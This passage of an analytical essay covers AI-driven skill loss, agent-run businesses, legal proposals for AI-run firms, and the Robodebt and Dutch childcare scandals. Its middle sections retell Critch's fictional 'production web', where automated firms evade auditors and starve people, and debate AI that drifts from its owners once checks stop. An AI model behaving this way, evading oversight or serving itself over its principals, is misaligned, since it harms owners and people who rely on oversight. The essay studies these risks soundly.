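Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, derive how much work people must keep doing to stay as skilled as they are. Let *h* be the workers' involvement, from 0 if the AI does everything to 1 if they take a full part. It can stand for the share of cases that people work themselves, though closer review also counts. Workers learn at rate φ when they are involved and the AI fails, which happens with probability π. They forget at rate γ when the AI does the work for them. Their skill stays constant when learning equals forgetting:

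φ × π × *h* = γ × (1 − *h*), so *h* = γ/(φπ + γ).

The table uses the rates from the paper's numerical example, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. The last column applies them repeatedly to show how long workers would take to recover from one period without any involvement.

| AI's failure rate | Involvement that keeps skill constant | Periods of full involvement to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 86% | 5.2 |
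| 1% | 98% | 52 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 525 |

As failures become rarer, people get less practice but go on forgetting. At a 1% failure rate, the firm would have to keep people involved in nearly everything, which would use up most of the saving from AI. *The Institutional Window* applies the formula to five occupations. The figure is highest for radiology, where doctors would have to handle 92% of cases themselves. The paper's learning and forgetting rates are rough placements, not estimates.

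The formula rests on strong assumptions. It applies to workers who are less productive than the AI, and it assumes they learn only from failures. It implies that they would learn nothing if the AI never worked, although people learned these trades before AI existed. A firm could also switch the AI off and let its staff practise, so they would not need 525 periods to recover. A weaker point still holds: staff no longer get practice by accident when the AI is reliable, so the firm has to arrange it.

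People may also learn by checking answers that turn out to be right. *The Institutional Window* adds this possibility with a number κ, which compares what a worker learns from checking a correct answer with what the worker learns from a failure:

*h* = γ/(φ(κ + π(1 − κ)) + γ).

If κ is 0.5, the required involvement rises only from 48% to 54% as the failure rate falls from 30% to 1%. The paper argues from the mammogram experiment that κ is probably close to zero, but that experiment measured whether people notice wrong suggestions, not what they learn from checking right ones. The paper calls κ the most valuable parameter to estimate.

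### Why a firm may let the skill go

A firm wants its workers to be only skilled enough to step in when the AI fails, because practice reduces output and skilled workers cost more. In Singh and colleagues' numerical example, where the AI's productivity is 0.5, the firm's target skill level for its workers is about 0.25. If the firm expected the AI to fail 30% of the time in the next period instead of 35%, the target would fall to about 0.08 under the same equations. A more reliable AI thus makes skill harder to maintain and gives the firm less reason to maintain it.

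Hospitals face a harsher version of this choice, because patients can be harmed when doctors practise their skills without AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If a clinic examined 10,000 patients a year and switched the AI off for a tenth of them to keep its doctors in practice, it would miss adenomas in about 80 more patients. If the AI were otherwise unavailable for 1% of examinations, and doctors without this practice found adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients, the practice would prevent only about 6 misses. It would prevent more misses than it caused only if the clinic had at least a 12% chance each year of losing the AI for the whole year.

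The clinic might rationally decide against having its doctors regularly work without AI. But if every clinic did the same and a faulty update disabled the AI they all used, none could send its patients to a neighbour with practised doctors. A clinic that maintains its doctors' skills therefore also protects other clinics' patients, but it has no reason to consider that benefit when deciding. Practising on simulated cases would lead to fewer missed adenomas than practising on patients, and Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it alongside routine work without AI. Working without AI may also lead to fewer additional missed adenomas than these trials suggest, since many observational studies have found no benefit from the AI.

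Firms can also have a reason to keep workers involved instead of delegating to AI. Workers prefer jobs that build skills they can sell elsewhere, so a firm that cannot offer higher pay might attract them this way. In Singh and colleagues' model, this incentive can shift practice from the least skilled workers to the most skilled, and sometimes increases total practice. The incentive disappears once few other employers still pay for the skill.

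### Fewer beginners

Reviewers learn to recognise a bad result by doing routine work, usually as beginners. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Missing Junior Loop", in which firms automate that work and so stop training the experts who would later check the AI. Each firm has little reason to prevent this, because a beginner it trains may leave for a rival.

The shortage would appear years after firms stopped hiring beginners. Suppose an industry has 3,000 senior buyers, who each spend ten years learning the job and then 30 years in a senior post. About 100 retire each year. If the industry stops hiring beginners today, the number of senior buyers stays the same for ten years, because people already in training replace those who retire. It then falls by 100 a year. If firms notice the shortage in year 15 and start hiring beginners again, the first of them become senior in year 25, when half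 the 3,000 posts are empty.

Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners, but how much of this is due to AI is disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap was 16% in their November 2025 version, which used payroll data on 4.6 million American workers.

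The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, while total headcount had not noticeably changed. A shortage of experts would begin this way, since firms can hire fewer beginners for years before they employ fewer people. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Openings for young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market explains part of the decline there. Even the American gap does not establish that experts will be scarce, because some of the missing beginners may be learning similar skills in other jobs.

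### Taking the work back

Hospitals have gone back to working without AI fairly easily. The Norwegian doctors gave up their AI after roughly 100 or more examinations each and then found about as many polyps as before they had it. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried an AI for three months, found polyps no more often with it, and stopped using it. In both cases, though, the AI only assisted the doctors, who still carried out every examination themselves. The clinics had not delegated the work to it or dismissed anyone, so they had no one to rehire or retrain.

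Going back to human buyers would cost the shop more. Suppose it once employed two buyers at $80,000 a year each, and new buyers must work alongside the agent for a year before they can replace it. The shop would pay $160,000 in wages that year and get little for it. That equals what it saved in one year by dismissing the old buyers, so the cost of retraining alone would not stop it from going back. The larger obstacle is that it would then pay $160,000 more every year than rivals who still use agents.

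Returning to human staff is also much harder if many firms attempt it at once. In the industry with 1,500 senior buyers left for 3,000 posts, one shop can fill its posts by offering higher pay, but half the posts across the industry will stay empty whatever the shops offer. A fault in a widely used model would put firms in this position, because they would all want people back in the same month. Christiano's worry that people may have no comparably efficient alternative to AI applies here even if no AI system resists.

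A firm can make it cheaper to return work to people by having them keep doing some of it. If the shop keeps one of its two buyers working on real orders, that buyer can handle the most important purchases in an emergency and train a second buyer. This costs $80,000 a year, which the shop would have to treat as insurance, since in most years it would get nothing for the money.

### Whether AI can train people instead

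AI might also help people learn the skills they need to check it. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to produce experts faster. A beginner could work through a thousand difficult purchases in a few months, including rare frauds that a buyer meets once in a career. If this practice shortened a ten-year apprenticeship to three years, the industry in the example would recover far sooner.

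There is some evidence for this. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI and 39.5% with it. After the AI was removed, they found polyps in 36.3%, but this was no clear improvement on the period before AI once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors.

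The design of the tool seems to matter. In the experiment with GPT-4, a second group of students used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and their exam scores did not fall. Singh and colleagues describe similar workplace rules, such as making people commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. These rules slow people down, so firms that adopt AI to save time will be tempted to skip them and may make little use of teaching tools that work.

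AI can also document work better than people do. When the shop's last buyer retires, much of what she knows about suppliers leaves with her, whereas an agent can record every bid, price and reason. A new buyer could take over faster with this record than with her paper files. The record is most useful when the agent is honest and the shop just wants to change direction. If the owner suspects the agent of misconduct, its record is poor evidence. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, had to work with some spoofed transcripts. The shop would need records from another source, such as invoices and delivery slips, and someone who knows enough about buying to spot where they differ from the agent's.

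## Automated firms that trade with each other

A shop that rehires human buyers still needs suppliers who will deal with them. If every supplier's AI agent requires an answer within seconds, even a skilled buyer will be too slow. Those suppliers may in turn buy from automated mines, hauliers and toolmakers. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes where this could lead in a fictional story about a "production web", a network of automated companies that supply each other and no longer need people.

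### The production web

The story begins with software that analyses a company's cash flow and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff without them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Mines, builders and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything, and together they can operate without outside suppliers. One company then develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the network have replaced all their workers, who retire on generous terms.

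For a while goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies harm anyone. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or just appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals threaten human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended facilities. The companies gradually destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

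Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the others relax theirs. All three versions end the same way, which Critch compares to a group walking to a restaurant. The group arrives no matter who is in front, and stragglers catch up. In his story, competition keeps automation going. If one shop owner refuses to automate, customers move to a shop that has, so the refusal changes who automates but not how much automation there is. He therefore thinks that fixing or shutting down individual AI systems would not be enough, and that societies would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

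The three versions show that the outcome need not depend on who automates first, but they leave open whether competition is strong enough to drive every step. Critch acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

### When a network can run without people

Economists have an exact test for whether a group of industries can sustain itself. Suppose that a network produces only ore and machines, and uses up both in production:

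| To make | Ore used | Machines used |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of ore | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One machine | 0.4 | 0.1 |

To make 100 of each, the network uses 60 units of ore and 40 machines, which leaves a surplus of 40 units of ore and 60 machines. The Hawkins–Simon condition tests whether such a surplus is possible. Each good must use up less than one unit of itself per unit made, and the following number must be positive:

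(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60.

The first product describes what each industry has left after supplying itself, and the second describes how much the two industries take from each other. If a machine needed more than 2.4 units of ore, the number would be negative and the network would run down its stocks whatever mix of goods it produced.

The network can also use its surplus to grow. With 100 units of ore and 75 machines, it can make 200 units of ore and 150 machines. It can keep doubling its output this way without selling anything to people, as long as it needs no other inputs.

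Now suppose that each machine also takes an hour of a technician's time, and that no machine can do this work. If technicians supply 50 hours, the network can make at most 50 machines. If they strike, it can make none, and mining stops too once the existing machines wear out. A strike would have the same effect if each machine took only a minute of human work. An economy could therefore be 99.9% automated and still depend on people. The technicians could demand much of the surplus in return for their work, which is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit control. But the more they charged, the more profitable it would be to build a machine that replaced them.

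Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, presented an economic framework in which a "machine-only" economy is feasible. Real automated firms still lack several essential inputs:

- **Physical work.** People stock the shelves, make the coffee and repair the equipment.
- **Chips.** People build and run the factories that make AI chips, and those factories depend on specialised suppliers that also employ people.
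- **Energy.** People build and maintain power stations and electricity grids.
- **Legal standing.** An agent generally needs a person or a human-owned company to hold property and sign contracts for it.

Replacing people in chip factories and power stations would require large investments in robots, but a legislature could grant legal standing at almost no cost.

### Who would buy the output

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms lose sales when workers lose their wages. In the ore and machine network, however, the two industries sell to each other. Falling wages could ruin an online shop while firms that supply automated factories kept growing.

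Owners normally invest so that they can consume more later. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models how machines' output could end up going entirely into making more machines, even though people own all the firms. Each machine's software determines how much of its output goes into new machines, which run the same software, and how much is left for people. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and leaves the rest for people. Small errors in the software create machines that make slightly more than one. If a faulty type makes 1.05 copies of itself per generation and nothing holds it back, it will grow from 1% of all machines to a majority in about 95 generations.

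Market prices can keep faulty machines from spreading if buyers can see exactly what software each machine runs. Faulty machines then sell for less, so firms use fewer of them and they eventually disappear. But if buyers have only an imperfect measure of each machine's output, small faults are hard to detect. As a fault gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks faster than the advantage in making copies, so some faults are always small enough to spread. With any imperfect measure, however accurate, the only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

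Small faults also spread slowly, so people might have a long time to notice that they were getting less. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) raised two other doubts about an earlier draft. Rising costs could slow machines that copy themselves, and people might have better ways to contract with machines than the model allows. *The Selfish Machine* argues that people decide which AI systems to keep and can select for docility, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. It accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. In Ely and Szentes's model, people also choose which machines to buy, but using an imperfect measure. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well people can inspect what they buy and whether they can correct a fault after it has spread.

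### Why shareholders would lose out

Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments under Critch's post. If each company's AI does what its shareholders want, he argued, it will automate and invest as hard as its rivals do, but it will also use the proceeds to benefit the shareholders, who would not want it to destroy their drinking water. An AI chief executive that served its board would warn the board of the coming disaster and help it negotiate with other companies. In his view, competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why people stop receiving the benefits. He concluded that the AI systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

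Christiano also thought that companies could look after people without falling far behind. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the loss is about 31%.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that it will then serve the board less well, but the board accepts this because rival boards are doing the same. The boards would all prefer to slow down together, but they fail to reach an agreement. Small losses can then compound. If each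 decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted and nobody corrected the difference, only 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions.

Christiano answered that an AI that drifts away from its owners' wishes as soon as they stop checking is a central example of misalignment. Critch then suggested that the parts of different societies that maximise production might cooperate with each other better than the societies do. Christiano asked for a concrete example and pointed out that an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would lose business, so competition would not favour such cooperation. The exchange ended without agreement on this point.

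Critch gives a plausible reason why boards would stop checking, the same one the shop had for dropping its clerk when approvals took four hours. He explains less well why an AI that had served its owners faithfully would turn against their basic interests once the checks stopped. The story's ending therefore seems to need some misalignment, though perhaps less than a sudden takeover would. Carl Shulman, another commenter, added that a few governments are powerful enough to restrain companies and would have strong reasons to do so if their own AI advisers warned them honestly. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that competing societies would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century.

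### Agents that have run businesses

Attempts to let AI agents run businesses have been small and mostly unprofitable. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of its model Claude ran a shop in the company's lunchroom with help from Andon Labs. The agent lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Newer models, better tools and a requirement to research prices and delivery times before making an offer largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and stepped in when the agent made mistakes. It was once about to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price, which American law forbids.

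Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. An automated firm in which AI managers supervise AI workers could have this problem at every level.

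Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. According to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, an agent opened a café in Stockholm in April after arranging the electricity, job advertisements and permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. Within about a month it had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

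The company's San Francisco store has done no better. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the store's AI agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded the agent of a policy it had written and forgotten. By September the store had no customers and was losing money fast, according to *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026).

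In its latest test, Andon Labs gave three leading models five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money over the 77 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, losing an average of $89 per business without selling anything. Few new businesses make a profit in their first three days, and the rules prohibited contacting strangers to find customers, so this test is weak evidence of how the agents would do over a year. Even so, these results fall far short of the record profits that Claude Opus 5 made in Andon Labs' simulation.

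Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, expects AI to close this gap quickly. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view that AI could already run a vending-machine business, and might be able to run a company like Walmart in two years and health care in five. He also warned established companies about AI-first rivals with "basically no humans in them at all". Petersson's company has a commercial interest in this forecast, and the results from its café and store do not yet support his timetable. But the lunchroom shop went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, so the present losses are also weak evidence of how agents will perform in 2028.

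Trade between agents has gone better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each told an agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company gave every agent $100 to spend. The agents haggled with each other for a week without asking anyone for approval, and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trials, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one and paid $2.45 less when buying, when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated both models' deals as equally fair.

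The participants were volunteers trading used goods with colleagues, and a company could more easily compare its agent's prices with market prices. But the result gives some support to Critch's worry about boards, because owners who cannot tell that their agent is making poor deals have no reason to check it more often.

### Bank accounts and legal standing

Agents can already use the ordinary payment system. Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper no way to pay, so that a person had to approve each purchase. A year later, each business in Andon Labs' test had an American bank account, a debit card and an account with the payment company Stripe. The automated companies in Critch's story escape human auditors by leaving the banking system, but these agents did not need to leave it. As long as that remains true, banks can record what agents spend and freeze their accounts.

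Legal standing is harder for an AI agent to obtain. Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that members govern through software, but an agent usually acts through a person or an ordinary company. Staff at the San Francisco store take instructions from an agent, but Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh discuss two ways to assign legal responsibility for what an AI agent does. The law could require every agent to have a registered human or company responsible for all its actions. But courts are reluctant to hold people liable for harm they could not foresee, and owners may give instructions as vague as "go make $1 million". Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person with assets that a court can seize.

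*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) combines the two in an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Identifiable people own it and AI agents run it. It can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. When the owners set it up, they give an AI manager a digital key, and the manager can issue limited permissions to other agents, such as to spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers check these permissions against a public registry. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace an action to the A-corp and its owners, even if the agent that took it was one of a thousand copies and no longer exists.

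The A-corp would also give agents a reason to obey the law. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and a court could take these away. AI managers would therefore be careful about which other agents they trusted with the A-corp's assets, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. This only requires agents to act in ways that protect the resources they need, even if they are not conscious and do not fear punishment.

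The threat is weak when the A-corp has little to lose. Suppose it could gain $20,000 by fraud, with a 30% chance that a court orders it to pay $100,000. The expected penalty is $30,000 if it owns at least $100,000, which makes the fraud unprofitable, but only $12,000 if it owns $40,000, which makes the fraud profitable. Arbel and colleagues would generally limit the owners' liability to what they had invested, but courts could make owners pay more if they had given the A-corp too little money. They also think the law will eventually have to require registration, because agents with something to hide would not register voluntarily.

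Hadfield and Koh raise further questions about such a system, including whether a single broken contract should stay on an agent's record forever. Permanent records discourage bad behaviour but also punish accidents. Agents might also erase or falsify their records. Governments might require agents to hold licences for work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, much as they license human professionals. The number of firms is also uncertain. Companies stop growing partly because large human organisations are hard to coordinate. If agents coordinate more easily, a few giant firms might replace the network of trading companies that Critch imagined. Much of the activity that contracts and registries are meant to make visible would then happen inside those firms.

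The proposal relies on agents wanting to keep and gain resources, the same motive that makes power-seeking dangerous. Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned agent would gather resources anyway, and that this is safer where courts can see and seize them. Other A-corps that profit from the legal order would also have a reason to resist one that broke it. The proposal works only while courts can enforce their orders, and by the end of Critch's story they no longer can.

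Arbel and colleagues also consider the objection that successful A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating much of the economy's wealth. They reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs or to everyone. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, who may respond by working less. Voters could also exclude A-corps from critical sectors or limit their size until they had proved trustworthy.

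A public registry would make those policies easier to enforce. But A-corps would also give automated firms the legal standing they now lack, and people would then depend on taxes and votes to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that taxes and votes would be enough in a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour.

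## Cost-driven automation of government

Only a government can tax automated firms or limit what they do, and governments have their own reasons to replace people with AI. A benefits office has no competitors, but its budget is fixed. Suppose its staff can decide 1,000 claims a week and 1,200 arrive. After a year, 10,400 people are waiting, and a new claimant waits more than ten weeks. A busy shop could use its extra income to hire staff, but the office earns nothing from extra claims. If software decides the simplest fifth of the claims without human approval, the staff have only 960 left to decide each week, and the queue starts to shrink.

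The lack of rivals also removes a safeguard. A shop that drops human review too early may lose customers, but claimants cannot take their claims to another government. Vendors add to the pressure to automate by offering low initial prices. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's use of their AI for $1. By the time the price rises, an agency that accepted may have lost the staff who used to do the work.

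Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI partly for efficiency and partly because other states do. Competition between states is slower than competition between shops, because citizens don't quickly leave a country over a slow tax office. It is probably strongest in defence, where a state that adopts AI more slowly could lose a war. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an incentive that has little to do with cost, which is control over officials. Officials sometimes take bribes, build up their own power or refuse orders they think are wrong. An AI system that works as intended does none of this, so a government that wants more control might choose AI even if it saves no money.

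### Officials who can refuse

This incentive leads to the first of two routes by which citizens could lose political influence. At present, the people who carry out laws use their judgement. A tax inspector can accept a late form, a clerk can tell a newspaper about an unlawful practice, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and so cannot treat the part of the population they come from too badly. AI could take over much of this work and also help the police to predict and prevent protests.

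Elections might still be held, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Laws might also grow too complicated for citizens to understand without AI of their own. An oversight board could still meet, but it might have to use more AI to understand the decisions it was reviewing.

How much citizens would lose depends on how often officials use their discretion to protect them. Two scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, provide some evidence.

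### Robodebt

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover money from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while on benefits. A royal commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings. The government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

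Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which tax records differed from what people had declared. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken the officers more than 40 years at their old pace. The new system told people to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not respond, or just confirmed the employer's figure, it spread their income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then charged them for any benefits that, on this average, they should not have received, and could add a 10% penalty. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people use the website.

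Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the second half. She correctly declares no income while on the benefit. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (an invented rule), she appears to owe $450 for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, or $5,850. With the 10 percent penalty, the system charges her $6,435, although she owes nothing.

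The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging earnings might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. By September 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers used to review that many files in a year. By late January 2017 the online system had used averaged earnings to charge 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

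A shop loses money when its agent makes a mistake, but the department gained money when people paid debts they did not owe, so the review condition gives a perverse result here. Suppose that a wrong debt averages $2,000 and 60% of people pay without complaint. Cancelling one then costs the department $1,200 on average, plus the reviewer's wages. A department that looks only at its budget has no reason to check until a court makes it pay the money back.

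That took years. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the department paused the scheme to improve it. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. While the scheme ran, an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest.

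The government changed course after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Their cases led it to seek advice from its Solicitor-General, who reached the same conclusion as the tribunal members. In November 2019, nearly three years after press coverage began, the government stopped basing debts on averaging alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled other debts. Some victims had gone without food or died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had hoped for.

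Robodebt is mixed evidence for the first route. It bypassed the compliance officers who would have called an employer and found the mistake. But the officials who ran it could have stopped it, and some tried. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes public servants who felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some of them left. Keeping people in government therefore protects citizens only if their superiors listen to them or outsiders can act on what they know.

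The way the scheme ended also fits poorly with the view that people's influence depends on being needed. Benefit recipients have little economic power over the state, yet they defeated it in court. They won slowly, and only because judges were willing to rule against the government and the government obeyed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The harm caused by the Dutch childcare allowance, which covers part of what parents spend on childcare, came more from a harsh law than from a faulty formula. Before the allowance began in 2005, government advisers recommended a hardship clause that would have let the tax authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet rejected the clause, in effect because the authority had so many payments to make that it should operate like a machine.

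In 2013, after a gang had claimed other benefits using false addresses, ministers demanded tougher action against fraud. The Dutch tax authority received €25 million a year for extra checks, but had to recoup that amount each year by reducing incorrect payments. A self-learning model selected suspicious applications, which staff then checked by hand. The model used Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory.

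Human review therefore increased. The funding paid for the equivalent of about 100 full-time staff, but they worked within rules that punished small mistakes severely. If the authority suspected a childcare agency of fraud, it could stop payments to all the parents who used that agency before investigating any of them. A mother who received €9,000 a year could have to repay all of it if she could not prove that she had paid the last €100 of her own contribution. If the authority suspected malice or gross negligence, it denied her a personal repayment plan, and she owed €375 a month for two years.

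The savings target also made decisions harder to contest. To meet it, the authority moved staff to monitoring work in late 2018 when they should have been handling objections. A new director then had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, concluded that the prospect of recovering money had encouraged officials to look for fraud even where there was none.

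The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected families from their homes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The minister responsible for childcare received letters from victims as early as December 2013. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in 2017, but the highest administrative court continued to uphold demands for full repayment of the benefit until October 2019. Pressure from parents, the Ombudsman and members of parliament led to an inquiry, and the government resigned in January 2021.

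Compensation has been slow as well. In January 2025, a committee warned that it could take 20 years unless the government stepped in, NL Times (2025) reported. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the finance ministry also compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. At €30,000 each, that would come to €600 million.

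Robodebt's software applied a fixed calculation, and the Dutch model chose applications for people to check. Neither was an autonomous agent pursuing a goal of its own, so the scandals provide no evidence about how misaligned agents behave. They are better evidence of the incentive to delegate, because both governments based their treatment of people on savings targets and ignored warnings for years. An autonomous agent would be harder to correct if nobody could state the rule it followed, whereas a lawyer could explain to a judge what was wrong with Robodebt's calculation.

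### A state that can do without its citizens' taxes

The second route starts with the state's income and could happen even if every official kept their job. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could undo the bargain that Charles Tilly described in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), in which rulers made concessions to the people who supplied their taxes and soldiers. If AI produces most of the economy's output, taxes on its profits could replace taxes on wages, and the state would have less reason to educate its citizens or protect their freedoms. It would also depend less on the voluntary cooperation that makes ordinary taxes much easier to collect.

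Paying people an income from AI profits would not restore the leverage they had as taxpayers. If many workers who each pay $15,000 a year in tax refuse to pay, the government has a problem. If they lose their jobs and receive $30,000 a year from the state instead, they have no tax to withhold, and the government can threaten to cut their income. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state at a time when the state had less reason to listen to them.

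Pensioners supply little labour and often pay less tax than workers, but politicians in democracies court them because they vote. This suggests that votes can replace economic influence for a large group while the rest of the population still works, but nobody knows whether they would if hardly anyone worked. The state would still need revenue, and if a few AI companies supplied most of it, they might gain the bargaining power that taxpayers lost. That would concentrate power, although top officials might lose power too.

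### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states" funded mainly by oil to illustrate how a government that needs little tax can become more independent of its people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison in a proposal to tax AI use. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are fairly rich countries that have spent oil money on public services and government jobs. Rulers can use such spending to keep people loyal without giving them a say. On this theory, a state funded mainly by AI could leave its citizens comfortable but politically weak.

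Statistical studies disagree about whether oil has this effect. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. Ross suggested that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for representation, and that oil revenue also pays for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from others in many ways, and some were ruled by monarchs before anyone found oil there, so a comparison between countries can mistake the effects of that history for the effects of oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data reaching back well before the 1970s to track whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals.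 They also compared oil producers with similar countries that had little oil, to estimate how the producers would have developed without it. They found no general tendency towards authoritarian rule, and some of their estimates linked greater reliance on these resources to more democracy.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. After governments nationalised the industry and kept the money, they argued, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This fits the theory, which is about the government's income rather than the oil in the ground, but it limits the evidence to a few decades and a limited number of countries.

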